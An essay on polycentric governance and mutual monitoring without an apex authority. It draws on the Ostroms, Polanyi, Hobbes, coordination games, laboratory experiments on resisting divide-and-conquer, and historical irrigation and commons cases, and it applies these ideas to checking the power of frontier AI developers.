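# Polycentric governance and mutual monitoring without an apex authority

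## What polycentric governance is and the problem it answers

Polycentric governance is a way of running common affairs through many centres of authority. The centres are formally independent, with none above the rest, and they adjust to each other under a general set of rules. Two political scientists at Indiana University, Vincent Ostrom (1919–2012) and his wife Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012), did most to develop the idea. Vincent worked mainly on city government and constitutions. Elinor worked mainly on fisheries, forests and irrigation canals, for which she won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009.

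Polycentric governance answers an old problem called the regress of oversight: an overseer with final authority needs oversight too. Suppose the person to fear is the head of a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how AI companies use their own systems internally, sketches such a case. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next system and, with nobody checking them, begin to use it to consolidate power. Putting someone over the executive, such as a board, a regulator or a president, doesn't solve the problem if that overseer can overrule everyone and nobody can overrule them. The overseer is then an apex authority, in the same unchecked position that made the executive dangerous, and adding another overseer above them just gives that position to someone else.

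In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) traced the question to classical sources. The Roman poet Juvenal asked it about husbands who put their wives under guard, because he thought the guards were no more trustworthy than the wives. About five centuries earlier, Plato had thought it absurd that a city's guardians should need oversight. Plato's answer avoids an endless chain of guardians, but only if the city never picks a bad one.

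Current proposals for AI have the same problem. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) observes that no AI laboratory has yet said who outside the company can stop anything, and proposes a supervisor inside each one, with an employee's access, independent funding and the authority to halt a defined set of actions. This supervisor would be a much stronger check than an evaluator who can only publish a report, but it would also be a new office with power over a frontier developer, and someone would have to keep it within its defined set of actions. If a higher office does that, the higher office needs an overseer too. Under the polycentric alternative, the overseers check one another, so each body can block the others on some matters and they can block it on different ones.

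### One final authority or many

Vincent Ostrom's *Polycentricity* (1972) distinguishes monocentric from polycentric political systems by who may determine, enforce and alter legal relationships. In a monocentric system, a single office or decision structure holds all of these powers, along with an "ultimate monopoly" over legitimate coercion. In a polycentric system, many officials and bodies hold limited and fairly autonomous shares of these powers, and none has that monopoly.

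Ostrom accepted that every political system involves some inequality of power, because laws do not enforce themselves and some people must be able to punish others. A polycentric system is meant to limit that inequality, so that those who rule are also bound by rules. Systems can be polycentric to different degrees, and a mostly monocentric state can contain polycentric parts, or the reverse. A polycentric system lasts only while no single group controls all its governing bodies at once. Vincent Ostrom (1991), in *The Meaning of American Federalism*, gave the example of the American party machines after the Civil War. A boss who chose the winning candidates for the legislature, executive and courts could override the separation of powers without changing the constitution.

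The term came from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, whose book *The Logic of Liberty* (1951) described two kinds of order. In a directed order, one authority coordinates everybody through a chain of command. In a "spontaneous" or polycentric order, many people act independently and adjust to one another within general rules. Polanyi's main example was science. *Polycentricity* (Aligica and Tarko, 2012) explains that he thought researchers succeed because each is free to choose a line of work in light of what the others have found. They share the ideal of truth, but no central office could turn it into instructions, because nobody knows the result beforehand. Polanyi made the same argument about courts and, against central planning, about markets. He also described the idea mathematically, in a passage quoted in *Markets as 'causal spread'* (2020). Some problems with many interdependent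 centres are too complex to calculate exactly, but one can approximate a solution by adjusting one centre at a time while treating all the others as fixed.

Vincent Ostrom also argued that a directed order, which relies on a chain of command, works as designed only if the person at the top knows everything and the subordinates obey perfectly. When they are ordinary people, the leader gets overloaded, subordinates slant their reports to please the leader, and the leader loses control.

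Polanyi and Ostrom disagreed about whether government needs a single ultimate authority, which is the point that matters for the regress. Polanyi, as Ostrom read him, thought that independent scientists, traders and judges would still need some oligarchy to hold that authority, which would leave nobody to check the oligarchy. Ostrom held that government itself could be polycentric, and that people could enforce a constitution against those in power only if it was. He also came to distrust the word "spontaneous". In the 1991 book, he wrote that a federal system takes a good deal of deliberate design, and that nobody should expect a democratic society to emerge and sustain itself unplanned.

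### The defence of untidy cities

Ostrom encountered Polanyi's term only after reaching the idea another way. American reformers of the 1950s complained that a typical metropolitan area had "too many governments and not enough government" because cities, counties and special districts overlapped in what looked like organised chaos. The reformers wanted a single government for each region, an arrangement nicknamed "Gargantua". In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren (1961) replied that people should study how the existing system worked before judging it pathological. They chose "polycentric" for want of a better word; the alternative was "multinucleated".

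They argued that no single boundary suits every public problem. A playground matters to a neighbourhood, while the smog over Pasadena forms across a much wider area, so Pasadena cannot control it alone. They granted that Gargantua, a single government for the whole metropolitan area, would be the right size for harbours, airports and imported water. But its residents might wait two or three years for a sidewalk, even when they were paying for it themselves.

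Lakewood, a new housing development in Los Angeles County, became a small city that chose its own services but had a large organisation produce them at large-organisation cost. *A Role for Cooperatives in Managing and Governing Common Pool Resources* (Allen, 2013) reports that the neighbouring city of Long Beach proposed to annex Lakewood, and residents expected higher property taxes and a loss of say over their own affairs. In 1954 they incorporated as a city and bought services by contract. The county sold policing in units of one patrol car on continuous duty with its supporting services. A city under this plan could buy from the county, find another supplier or do the work itself, and private firms took on jobs such as street sweeping.

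Water was a harder case. Los Angeles built the first big aqueduct into the area on its own, then made neighbouring communities join the city if they wanted to drink from it. For a while, control of a resource the others needed allowed one centre to absorb them. Resistance eventually blocked further projects of that kind, and a coalition of cities negotiated the next aqueduct, from the Colorado River, by consent. Meanwhile, water suppliers took their disputes over shared underground basins to the state courts.

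That last fact complicates the case for doing without an apex authority. Under the original 1961 definition, the units of a polycentric system may have "recourse to central mechanisms to resolve conflicts", and the Californian cities did have a state above them, with its own judges and legislature. Vincent Ostrom later replaced "central" with "mediating" in the reprint in *The Meaning of American Federalism*, and a later chapter adds that noncentral ways of resolving conflict also exist. Perhaps they do, but the Los Angeles evidence cannot establish that. It shows that local agencies went to some lengths to settle matters among themselves, because appealing to a higher authority meant losing their independence.

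Nor did Ostrom and colleagues claim that a fragmented system always works well. The 1972 paper restates three conditions that it must meet to perform efficiently:

1. The units of government match the scale of the effects they deal with, so that different public goods can have units of different sizes.
2. The units develop ways to cooperate on joint activities that benefit them all.
3. Some further arrangement exists for handling and resolving conflicts among them.

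### What it is easy to mistake for a polycentric system

Early critics read the 1961 paper as a "market model" of government. Ostrom answered that economic theory itself predicts that markets will fail to supply public goods, since people who pay nothing still benefit. Suppliers did compete in Lakewood, but their customer was the city, which made collective decisions for its residents and could require them to pay. A market is one kind of polycentric order. Courts and federations are others, and they rely more on legal argument and vetoes than on prices.

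*Recognizing Varieties of Polycentric Governance* (McGinnis, 2015) sets three conditions for polycentric governance. There must be many centres, their jurisdictions must overlap so that they have some people, resources or institutions in common, and they must share a body of law or at least norms and understandings. The number of centres does little to distinguish polycentric governance from anarchy, which also has many. Without any overlap, the result approaches Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which each person stands alone. Ostrom answered the charge of chaos by arguing that a truly chaotic arrangement would not last, so one that does last must have an order that observers have yet to explain. This seems a little hasty, because a blood feud can also be orderly and long-lived. Persistence is evidence of a pattern, but whether the pattern is any good depends on conditions like the three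 above.

Polycentric governance is probably most often confused with decentralisation, because the two can look identical when there is no conflict. In a decentralised system, a centre has delegated some of its authority and can presumably take it back. Allen describes a polycentric system as "un-centralized", meaning that its parts' authority was never delegated by a centre. A chief executive who sets up an internal review board and may dissolve it has decentralised. The difference becomes visible when the board refuses to approve something, because the executive can respond by dissolving it.

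### The commons and the eight principles

Elinor Ostrom began with the same Californian water, studying a coastal groundwater basin where public and private producers had pumped so much that the sea was seeping in. She later took part in studies of police departments, and the results went against the case for merging them. Her best-known work concerns the general problem of which the groundwater basin is an example. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), sorts goods by how hard it is to keep people from using them and by how far one person's use leaves less for others.

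| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves about as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to keep people out** | Common-pool resources: groundwater, fisheries, forests, irrigation systems | Public goods: peace and security, national defence, weather forecasts |
| **Easy to keep people out** | Private goods: food, clothing, cars | Toll goods: theatres, private clubs |

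The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herders on an open pasture will each keep adding animals until the grass is gone, and many readers concluded that only private ownership or the state could save common-pool resources. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues read more than 500 case studies to find a small set with comparable information. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had worked out rules about who could fish where and how, and 11 had no organisation. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well, a better rate than among the government-run systems in the sample.

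She then tried to find the particular rules that made for success, and could not. They varied too much from place to place: the case studies described 27 different rules just on who might use a resource. So she looked for regularities at a more general level, and published eight of them in *Governing the Commons* (1990) as "design principles". With the later refinements that she adopted in the lecture, they come to this:

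1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people put in is in proportion to what they take out.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. The users, or monitors who answer to them, keep watch on both the users and the resource.
5. Penalties start very low and rise for those who keep breaking the rules.
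6. Users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, several layers of organisation share the work of governing it.

The fishers and farmers did not have this list in mind, and Ostrom later wondered whether "best practices" would have been a less confusing name. A review by Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás examined over 100 studies that had assessed the principles, and about two-thirds of them supported the finding that lasting systems have most of these features and failed ones do not. This is good evidence of a correlation, but weaker evidence that a group in trouble could save itself by adopting the list. The seventh principle also assumes a government that could have intervened but chose to leave the users alone.

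Several papers now apply the principles to AI, including *From Firms to Computation* (2025) and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which translates monitoring into audits of data, model behaviour and the use of computing power and energy. Restraining the power of those who control AI resembles managing a commons in one important respect, because each party can gain by breaking a limit that the others keep, while all of them bear the harm. But no resource is being used up. Safety from a seizure of power is a public good, like peace and security in the table, since one person's enjoyment of it takes nothing from anyone else's. Irrigators who take too much lower the water in the canal, where their neighbours may notice, and after a bad season there is usually time to mend the rules before the next. A breach by a frontier AI developer may have no effect that outsiders can see,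 and a large enough breach might leave nobody able to punish it. The principles about monitoring, penalties and disputes can still be tried, but the ones about dividing up a harvest have little to apply to.

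## How rules can bind rulers when nobody stands above them

The fishers and farmers Elinor Ostrom studied made their own rules under governments that could have overridden them but, in the successful cases, mostly left them alone. Vincent Ostrom studied what makes a government itself follow its own rules when it would rather not. The usual answer is a constitution, but the people with the power to enforce a constitution are the officials it is meant to restrain.

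### A contract with oneself

Ostrom presents this as a paradox in the 1972 paper. For a law to limit a government, someone must enforce it against that government, but only officials have the authority to do so. They would be enforcing promises against themselves. Citing Rousseau's *The Social Contract*, Ostrom compares this to a person enforcing a contract made with himself. Nobody would rely on such a contract, because the only person who could object to a breach would be the one committing it.

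In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", so people need a common power to make them keep their agreements. He also thought that a commonwealth can have one system of law only if one person or assembly has final authority over it. Whoever has that authority can change the law at will, so he concluded that no law can bind them. In his view, sovereigns answered only to God, and no human court could call them to account. They could still suffer for governing badly. Ostrom, in the 1991 book, quotes Hobbes's list of "natural punishments", in which the negligent government of princes leads to rebellion and rebellion to slaughter.

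The English jurist John Austin reached much the same conclusion in 1832. He classed constitutional law as "positive morality". A constitution may express what people think a ruler ought to do, but on his view it is not really law, because nobody can enforce it against the sovereign.

Michael Polanyi offered part of a different answer. He wrote that tasks that depend on independent people adjusting to one another require "an institutional framework which will uphold independent positions". But on Ostrom's reading, he still left government to an oligarchy, so scientists would be free only as long as the oligarchy allowed it.

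Ostrom accepted Hobbes's conclusion for any society with a single ultimate centre of authority, and rejected only the premise that every society must have one. His best argument against that premise, in the 1991 book, starts from a case Hobbes allowed, a democracy in which an assembly of all the citizens is sovereign. The assembly can't decide anything until its members agree who may attend, how many make a quorum and how to count the votes. It can't have enacted those rules itself, because it needs them to enact anything. In this case, at least, people must share some rules before they have a sovereign.

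That is a good reply to the claim that all rules come from a ruler, but it gives no reason to think that the rules will survive a ruler. Ostrom knew this, and he cites Hobbes's own warning that a democracy ends when its people let a leader usurp power.

### Six conditions

Ostrom looked to the American constitution for a way to make the rules survive, and to *The Federalist*, the essays in which Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay defended it. The 1972 paper draws six conditions from the American case.

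1. The constitution is distinct from ordinary law. It consists of general, enforceable rules that divide the powers of government among several bodies.
2. The government cannot amend the constitution on its own authority. Any change has to go through a special procedure, separate from ordinary legislation.
3. Each body can use its essential powers independently of the others, and each can limit or veto what the others do. Ostrom thought that a body without a veto would not stay independent.
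4. Several governments have limited authority over the same people, so that a person who gets no remedy from one can try another.
5. Individuals have constitutional rights and can go to court to enforce them against officials. This requires judges and lawyers who are themselves independent.
6. Some citizens are willing to disobey. If they believe that a law or an official's act is unconstitutional, they challenge it, and they accept punishment if they turn out to be wrong.

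The fourth condition requires both several layers of offices and lower officials who do not depend on the ruler for their positions. Governors could do little to check a president who could dismiss them all. In federal republics, as *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024) points out, officials below the national level owe their positions to local politics, which gives them a reason to please people other than the president.

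Suppose a legislature votes itself a power that the constitution does not give it. It cannot make the act legal by amending the constitution, because it does not control the amendment process. A citizen refuses to comply and goes to court, the judges declare the act void, and an executive whom the legislature did not appoint declines to carry it out. If the judges exceed their powers, resistance has to start elsewhere, perhaps among legislators or state governments who can propose and ratify an amendment.

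The conditions avoid the regress of oversight by arranging overseers in a circle instead of a chain. In Ostrom's arrangement, no office specialises in enforcing the constitution. Who enforces it depends on who has broken it, so officials no longer have to enforce promises against themselves. He adds that nobody has yet worked out how a constitution could have a specialised enforcer, which is another reason not to rely on a new office to solve the problem.

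Unlike the others, the sixth condition depends on the character of citizens, so no drafter can write it into the constitution. Yet the mutual checks may not start working without it, because a court generally has to wait for somebody to bring a case, and officials who are content with an unlawful act won't bring one. Citizens also have to know what the constitution requires, so Ostrom wanted it to be law that ordinary members of the community could understand and use.

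All six conditions give people the means to resist, but don't ensure that they will. Following Madison, Ostrom relied on ambition to counter ambition, expecting officials to guard their own powers and the coalitions among them to shift too often for any one coalition to dominate for long. But a veto stops only a violator who respects it. If a president ignores a court's ruling, the judges have no troops to enforce it and need other officials to take a risk alongside them. Each of those officials will want to know what the others are going to do.

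### When each waits for the others

A small game shows the difficulty precisely. A court and a legislature can stop a violator only if both resist. Each loses 1 by resisting, whether or not the resistance works, and each loses 4 if the violation succeeds. The table gives the court's loss first and the legislature's second.

| | Legislature resists | Legislature stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Court resists** | 1, 1 | 5, 4 |
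| **Court stays out** | 4, 5 | 4, 4 |

Let *p* be the judges' estimate of the probability that the legislature will resist. If the court stays out, the violation succeeds and the court loses 4. If the court resists, it loses 1 for certain and a further 4 if the legislature stays out, so its expected loss is 1 + 4(1 − *p*). Resisting is better when this is less than 4, that is, when *p* is above 1/4. The legislators face the same calculation about the court. With other numbers, the threshold is the certain loss from resisting divided by the loss from a successful violation.

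Two outcomes are stable. If each body expects the other to resist, both will, and a violator who foresees this has no reason to try. If each expects the other to stay out, both stay out and lose 4, although they would have lost only 1 by acting together. The offices, their powers and the text of the constitution are the same in both cases, and only the expectations differ. This is probably the main gap in Ostrom's six conditions, since a country could meet the first five in full and still end up with neither body resisting.

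A clever violator would probably try to raise this threshold. Threatening the judges and legislators until they would lose 3 by resisting raises it from 1/4 to 3/4. Dividing the violation into four steps, each doing a harm of 1, works even better, because at each step they would lose as much by resisting as they could save. Legislators who see where the steps lead will count the whole harm of 4 from the start, but they will resist the first step only if they think the judges see it the same way.

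If there is a third centre, such as a state government, and any two of the three can stop the violator, the system is safer in one respect. A violator who captures one centre still faces the other two, who then play the first game. But a centre's resistance now matters only if exactly one of the others resists, because one centre cannot stop the violator alone and two can do so without the third. Resisting lowers a centre's payoff by 1, so it is worthwhile only when the chance that exactly one other centre will resist is above 1/4. Any centre that is sure both others will resist therefore does better by staying out.

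Three centres that all expect one another to resist therefore cannot be in a stable position. If each makes a definite choice, the stable outcomes are that none resists, or that two resist and the third benefits without resisting. Each would prefer to be the third. This problem, obeying a rule while leaving others the burden of enforcing it, is called second-order free-riding, and it occurs in villages as well as in constitutional systems.

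The temptation to leave resistance to others weakens the circle without ruining it, provided that the centres start with fairly high expectations of one another. Suppose they cannot settle who gets to stay out, and each resists with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that exactly one of the other two resists is then 2*q*(1 − *q*), which equals 1/4 when *q* is about 0.15 or about 0.85. Two or more centres resist about 94 per cent of the time at the higher value and about 6 per cent at the lower. The game also assumes that two centres together are strong enough to stop the violator, which may not be true if the violator is an AI developer far ahead of everyone else.

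### Paying one centre to look away

If everything depends on expectations, a constitution might work by changing them. This is roughly the theory in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997), which treats the policing of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Limits on officials last only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that officials find it in their own interest to respect them. A constitution helps by settling in advance what counts as a violation. Each citizen can then expect the others to react to the same event, so *p* rises for all of them at once. On this view, Ostrom was right to want a constitution that ordinary people could understand, but for a slightly different reason than his, which is that people need to know that others know the rules too.

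Unlike the game above, Weingast's model accounts for the fact that a violation rarely hurts everyone equally. A ruler can take from one group and share the proceeds with another. In the game above, a violator who reduces the legislature's loss from 4 to 1 removes its reason to resist, even if it expects the court to resist. The judges can work this out, so they don't resist either, and mutual enforcement fails even though the constitution hasn't changed.

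Cason and Mui (2012) tested how people behave in this position in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, using a laboratory game based on Weingast's model, with one leader and two responders. A successful transgression against a responder costs that person 6 but brings the leader only 3, because the other half is destroyed. The leader may take from both responders, or take from one and pass 1 of the 3 to the other. The transgression fails only if both responders pay to challenge it. If the players meet only once and care only about their own money, the responder who receives the 1 never challenges. The victim therefore has no reason to challenge alone, and the leader always takes from somebody.

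Weingast had emphasised repetition as a remedy for divide-and-conquer. A responder who benefits in one period may be the victim in a later one, so two responders who meet the leader repeatedly can agree to defend each other. Cason and Mui pointed out that leaders can also use repetition, by choosing any beneficiary who challenges them as the next victim, and the leaders in their experiment did so. Repeated play reduced divide-and-conquer, but leaders still chose it at least half the time. In a follow-up, the experimenters randomly reassigned the responders' labels each period so that the leader could not tell which of them had challenged before. Beneficiaries were then significantly more likely to resist.

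Communication made a bigger difference. When the two responders could privately signal whether they intended to challenge, leaders attempted divide-and-conquer much less often. The beneficiary's signal mattered most, because the victim already had a reason to resist and mainly needed to know whether the beneficiary would help. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, Cason and Mui (2015) found that free conversation raised the rate of successful joint resistance from 15 per cent with restricted messages to 58 per cent. In another experiment, they made every player a group, as most centres of authority are, and the groups resisted at the same rate as individuals had.

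The stakes in these experiments were small and nobody risked prison, but I expect the two practical lessons to carry over: bodies that are supposed to check a ruler need a private way to tell one another what they intend, and those who resist on somebody else's behalf need protection from reprisal. Ostrom's list includes neither. The experiments do support his sixth condition. Cason and Mui explain part of the resistance by supposing that some people dislike the leader's actions enough to lose money opposing them. Ostrom's citizens who accept punishment for a constitutional principle are people of this kind, and a circle without them would be much easier to bribe.

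### Whether a hidden apex remains

A follower of Hobbes could accept all this and still ask who decides when the centres disagree about what the rules mean. If a supreme court decides, it may be the real sovereign. A state may be the real sovereign instead if the centres can cooperate only with its backing.

The research on commons gives this objection some support. In *The Role of the State in Governing the Commons* (2014), the Harvard political theorist Jane Mansbridge argues that Elinor Ostrom never thought local groups could always manage without a state. Mansbridge finds four jobs for the state in Ostrom's book. It can threaten to impose a solution if the local parties fail to agree, which gives them a reason to negotiate. It can supply relatively neutral information, because each party tends to believe the facts that suit it. It can provide a place to negotiate where agreements are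 easy to reach and can be enforced. Afterwards, it can help monitor compliance and punish defectors. No world state exists to do these jobs for a problem such as global warming, so Mansbridge concludes that people must build overarching institutions to do them.

This reading is easier to reconcile with Vincent Ostrom than it first seems. Wagner (2005), in *Self-governance, polycentrism, and federalism*, takes him to hold that mixing hierarchy into a polycentric setting breeds conflict. But a state government that villagers must obey is still not an apex authority if courts, voters and neighbouring governments can stop it.

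On this reply, the irrigators' success may depend on a state that other institutions already hold in check. If so, the evidence from irrigation cannot show us how to hold a state in check, and we have to go back to the six conditions and whatever evidence there is for them.

A similar reply applies to supreme courts. The American Supreme Court can strike down an act of Congress, but it can't raise an army or a tax. It has the last word in a case, but this power is limited because others can change the rules for later cases. In 1895 it ruled against a federal income tax, and in 1913 the Sixteenth Amendment overturned the result. Ostrom worried more about a court that did too little. He argued that judges who find no grounds for limiting the powers of Congress remove themselves from the circle of mutual checks, and he thought the growing dominance of the central government was putting American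 constitutional democracy at risk.

In *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, McGinnis (2016) treats the shared rules that every polycentric system needs as something the centres maintain through their dealings with one another, rather than something placed above them. The rules hold because people act on them, and people act on them because they expect the rules to hold. Weingast's self-enforcing constitution has the same circular form, as does the use of money. The whole arrangement can therefore fail quickly once people stop believing in it.

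The best evidence would come from cases where the parties have no common superior. In the 1972 paper, Ostrom mentions private arbitration, which merchants, professional societies and even organised crime use to settle recurring disputes. Organised crime is the most telling example, because criminals generally cannot take one another to court. But people who trade repeatedly can punish a cheat by refusing further business, and it is much harder to stop dealing with one's government.

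Medieval Europe is a closer case. In 1075 Pope Gregory VII asserted the Church's independence from secular rulers. The Church claimed the right to judge whether rulers obeyed God's law, and could excommunicate those who did not. Ostrom, drawing on the legal historian Harold Berman, traces Western constitutional law to the long contest that followed between popes and emperors, who each sought supremacy. Law that limits rulers can apparently develop between powers with no common superior, though in this case it took centuries, during which the parties fought many wars.

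### One boss behind every office

A second weakness of Ostrom's circle is that one coalition may come to control all of the centres, as the American party bosses tried to do. In the 1972 paper, Ostrom draws on Moisei Ostrogorski, an early student of political parties, to argue that in a constituency of more than about 100,000 people, campaigning costs so much that the advantage goes to those who make a regular business of it. They put together slates of candidates and get them elected. The business has to cover its costs, which it can do by using the coercive powers of the offices its candidates win, provided the winners obey the boss. In the terms of the game, the centres have then become a single player, so nobody has to frighten or bribe them one at a time.

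Capture can happen without a boss. Wagner imagines a town of three landowners, Prima, Secundo and Terza. Prima wants to drain a marsh on her land and build a swimming pool, but the other two enjoy watching the birds there. They could pay her to keep the marsh. If the town has a legislature, they can instead vote to make it a public bird sanctuary and shift part of the cost on to her. The power that lets any two of the three stop a violator also lets them exploit the third. The third landowner's only protection is the rights in Ostrom's fifth condition and a court that will enforce them.

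Ostrom answered the problem of the boss partly by pointing to history. Bosses had built strong machines in several cities and states, but in nearly two hundred years none had captured every centre in the United States. He attributed this to the different ways Americans fill their offices. The House, the Senate and the presidency have different constituencies and terms, so a coalition large enough to pass a bill in one chamber may fail in the other, and overriding a president's veto requires yet another coalition. He opposed reformers who wanted disciplined parties on the British model because their plan would have made it easier for one coalition to capture every centre.

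The bosses' opponents could also work from the centres that the bosses did not control. In the 1991 book, Ostrom describes how the Progressive reformers changed the electoral rules in state after state by introducing primary elections. Any dissident could now challenge the party leaders' candidates, which sharply reduced the leaders' control over who could run for office. Ostrom acknowledges that the machines had meanwhile caused a great deal of corruption, which had damaged public law.

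The American record is encouraging, but it covers only one country, and Ostrom's own book contains a much worse case. The Soviet Union was in name a union of republics governed by councils ("soviet" means "council"). The Communist Party leadership ran all of its many formally separate bodies through strict discipline and secrecy. A list of offices and powers would not have shown this. To count the independent centres in a system, one must find out who chose the officeholders in each body and who can remove them. Bodies whose officeholders depend on the same party or patron should count as one.

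## Why people bound by a rule watch one another

Somebody has to notice a breach of the rules before a court, a legislature or a neighbour can resist it. Watching for breaches takes time, but everybody who keeps the rule benefits when one comes to light, whether or not they did the watching. Economists and political scientists have usually predicted that people will not monitor one another, even when they wrote the rules themselves, because each will leave the job to someone else. This is second-order free-riding again. The philosopher Jon Elster added that rewarding people for monitoring would raise the same problem, since someone has to supply the rewards.

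Irrigators' agreements to take turns would fail without monitoring, as Elinor Ostrom (1990) explains in *Governing the Commons*. A farmer whose crops are dying can save them by taking water out of turn, and everyone knows this when they make the agreement. Unless someone checks, they have little reason to trust a promise to wait, and writing rules is pointless. Standard theories solve this problem with an owner or ruler who keeps any surplus the group produces and so profits from catching cheats. The long-lasting groups in Ostrom's book had no such person, and no outside authority took part in their daily enforcement. The users monitored one another, or guards who answered to them did, and this became her fourth design principle. She concluded that monitoring must be less of a burden than the theory assumed, or benefit the monitor more.

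### Waiting for water in Valencia

The plain around the Spanish city of Valencia gets little rain, and over 80 per cent of its farms are smaller than a hectare. Eighty-four irrigators from two of its canals met in a monastery in 1435 to approve written rules for sharing the water and fining offenders. Many of the rules were already old, and farmers on these canals have met to revise them ever since.

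When water is low, which is most of the time, it passes along each channel from the first farm to the last. Each farmer in turn opens a gate and takes as much as the crops need, provided none goes to waste. A farmer who isn't ready has to wait for the next rotation, so the next in line works in the fields near the canal, where it is easy to see whether the farmers ahead are wasting water. Monitoring is even stronger in irrigation systems with timed turns, because the farmer who is finishing would like to run late and the farmer who is waiting would like to start early, and each prevents the other. Ostrom calls this kind of monitoring a by-product, since both farmers would have been there anyway.

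In *The Governance and Management of Irrigation Systems* (1993), Tang and Ostrom examined 47 case studies. Of the 37 they could classify by distribution procedure, 22 relied on fixed time slots alone. They describe these slots as self-enforcing, with little need for supervision, as long as the water arrives on time. On the government-run Dhabi Minor Watercourse, it often did not, because the agency's schedule for the larger canal did not match the farmers' schedule. A farmer's turn could come when the channel was empty, and farmers became less willing to cooperate.

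Valencia also has paid staff. Ditch-riders patrol each canal under an executive called a syndic, who must farm land on that canal. The canal's farmers elect the syndic every two or three years. They can judge the ditch-riders' and syndic's work well because they are standing beside the canal, and a syndic who allocates water unfairly can lose the job.

Disputes go to the Tribunal de las Aguas, a water court that meets on Thursdays outside the cathedral. The judges are the syndics of seven canals. A farmer can bring a complaint against a neighbour, a ditch-rider or a syndic, and there are no lawyers. A presiding officer questions the parties in front of a crowd, and the judges decide immediately under the rules of the canal involved. That canal's syndic takes no part in the decision, so the syndics judge one another's canals, a small example of mutual oversight.

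Two books of fines from Castellón, another irrigated district with a very similar system, record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, more than one a day. Guards started about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest, and the accuser received a third of the fine. About 200 fines a year were for taking water illegally. Ostrom estimates that some 1,000 farmers each had about 25 chances a year to steal, so the recorded rate of theft was 200 in 25,000, or 0.8 per cent. The guards must have missed some thefts, but even if the true rate was four times the recorded one, farmers obeyed about 97 per cent of the time.

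People may also accuse each other because of a quarrel. In 1486, one man in Castellón accused others of theft five times and was himself accused 13 times. Two families accounted for ten of these 18 cases. Thomas Glick, the historian who studied the records, found such feuds extremely rare.

### Detectives on horseback

When farmers take turns, watching takes little extra effort because the next farmer has to be there anyway. Nobody has to be in a meadow or a forest, so Japanese villages appointed guards. Margaret McKean, in *Making the Commons Work* (1992), describes three villages near Mount Fuji whose households shared land for thatch, animal fodder and firewood. The villages closed parts of this land until the headman declared the harvest open. On closed land, a guard did not need to inspect what people were cutting, because anyone there was already breaking the rules.

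In Hirano and Nagaike, young men called detectives patrolled the land every day on horseback. Hirano gave the job to the same men for a year and regarded it as one of the most prestigious a young man could have. In Nagaike every eligible man took a turn. Detectives could demand cash or sake from the people they caught and keep it for their own entertainment. Just before a harvest opened, when impatient households slipped in early, the detectives collected more sake than they could drink. Yamanaka, the poorest of the three villages, had no detectives, but anyone there could report an offence.

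The villagers expected the detectives to be tempted too, so they made them patrol in teams, where each man had witnesses. They also rotated the duty, so that the neighbours a man had watched would later watch him. This is a practical answer to the regress of oversight because it needs no permanent overseers. However, McKean reports that some detectives overlooked offences in return for favours.

A patrol in Hirano once found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles on closed land. The offenders thought the headman had set the opening date too late to save their vegetables. The patrol was outnumbered and outranked, so it had to refer the case to the village's leaders, who ordered the offenders to donate to the school.

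These villages also lived under the Tokugawa shogunate, a military government that lasted from the early 1600s until 1868. It held groups of five to ten households jointly responsible for one another's taxes and offences. McKean calls this unjust but efficient, because it gave every household a strong reason to keep its neighbours in line. The villages made and enforced their own rules for the commons, but part of their motive for enforcing them came from an authoritarian state.

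### Obeying so long as the others obey

The chance of collecting sake from offenders explains why a detective goes on patrol, but it explains less well why an ordinary farmer, who will probably catch nobody, bothers to look. Ostrom's explanation is that finding no offence is also useful. A farmer would be foolish to keep the rules while everyone else broke them, and can find out by looking whether they are. Earlier theories had counted monitoring that caught nobody as a pure loss.

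This idea builds on the political scientist Margaret Levi's work on taxpayers, whose behaviour she calls quasi-voluntary compliance. It is voluntary because most people choose to pay, but only "quasi" because the state punishes evaders it catches. People comply as long as the ruler keeps the bargain and other taxpayers also pay. For Levi, coercion supports cooperation by reassuring willing taxpayers that others are not taking advantage of them. In her account a ruler usually enforces the rules, whereas Ostrom gives that job to the users.

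Each user therefore promises to follow the rules, except in a dire emergency, if the others promise the same and act on it. Because the promise depends on what the others do, each user has a reason to monitor them, and monitoring makes the promise safer to keep. Ostrom thinks this cycle starts most easily when users write rules that take little effort to check.

In many mathematical models of repeated cooperation, such a promise cannot survive any cheating, because everyone cooperates until the first breach and nobody ever does again. Under those conditions, cooperation in Castellón would have collapsed within days, since the recorded thefts of water alone averaged about one every two days. These models also assume that everybody learns of every breach without any effort. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems* adds that people who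 rely only on conditional cooperation have very few punishments available. If one irrigator steals and the others respond by stealing too, they hurt the honest farmers along with the thief, whereas a fine hurts only the thief and lets everyone else keep cooperating.

Real users tolerate some offences and consider what they can infer from them. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in Yamanaka was taking wood illegally, and almost everyone knew it. Witnesses kept quiet because they sympathised and expected the hardship to pass. The thieves tried to take no more than they needed. In 1939, when other land the village used became less productive, Yamanaka closed its own commons so that offenders would be easier to spot.

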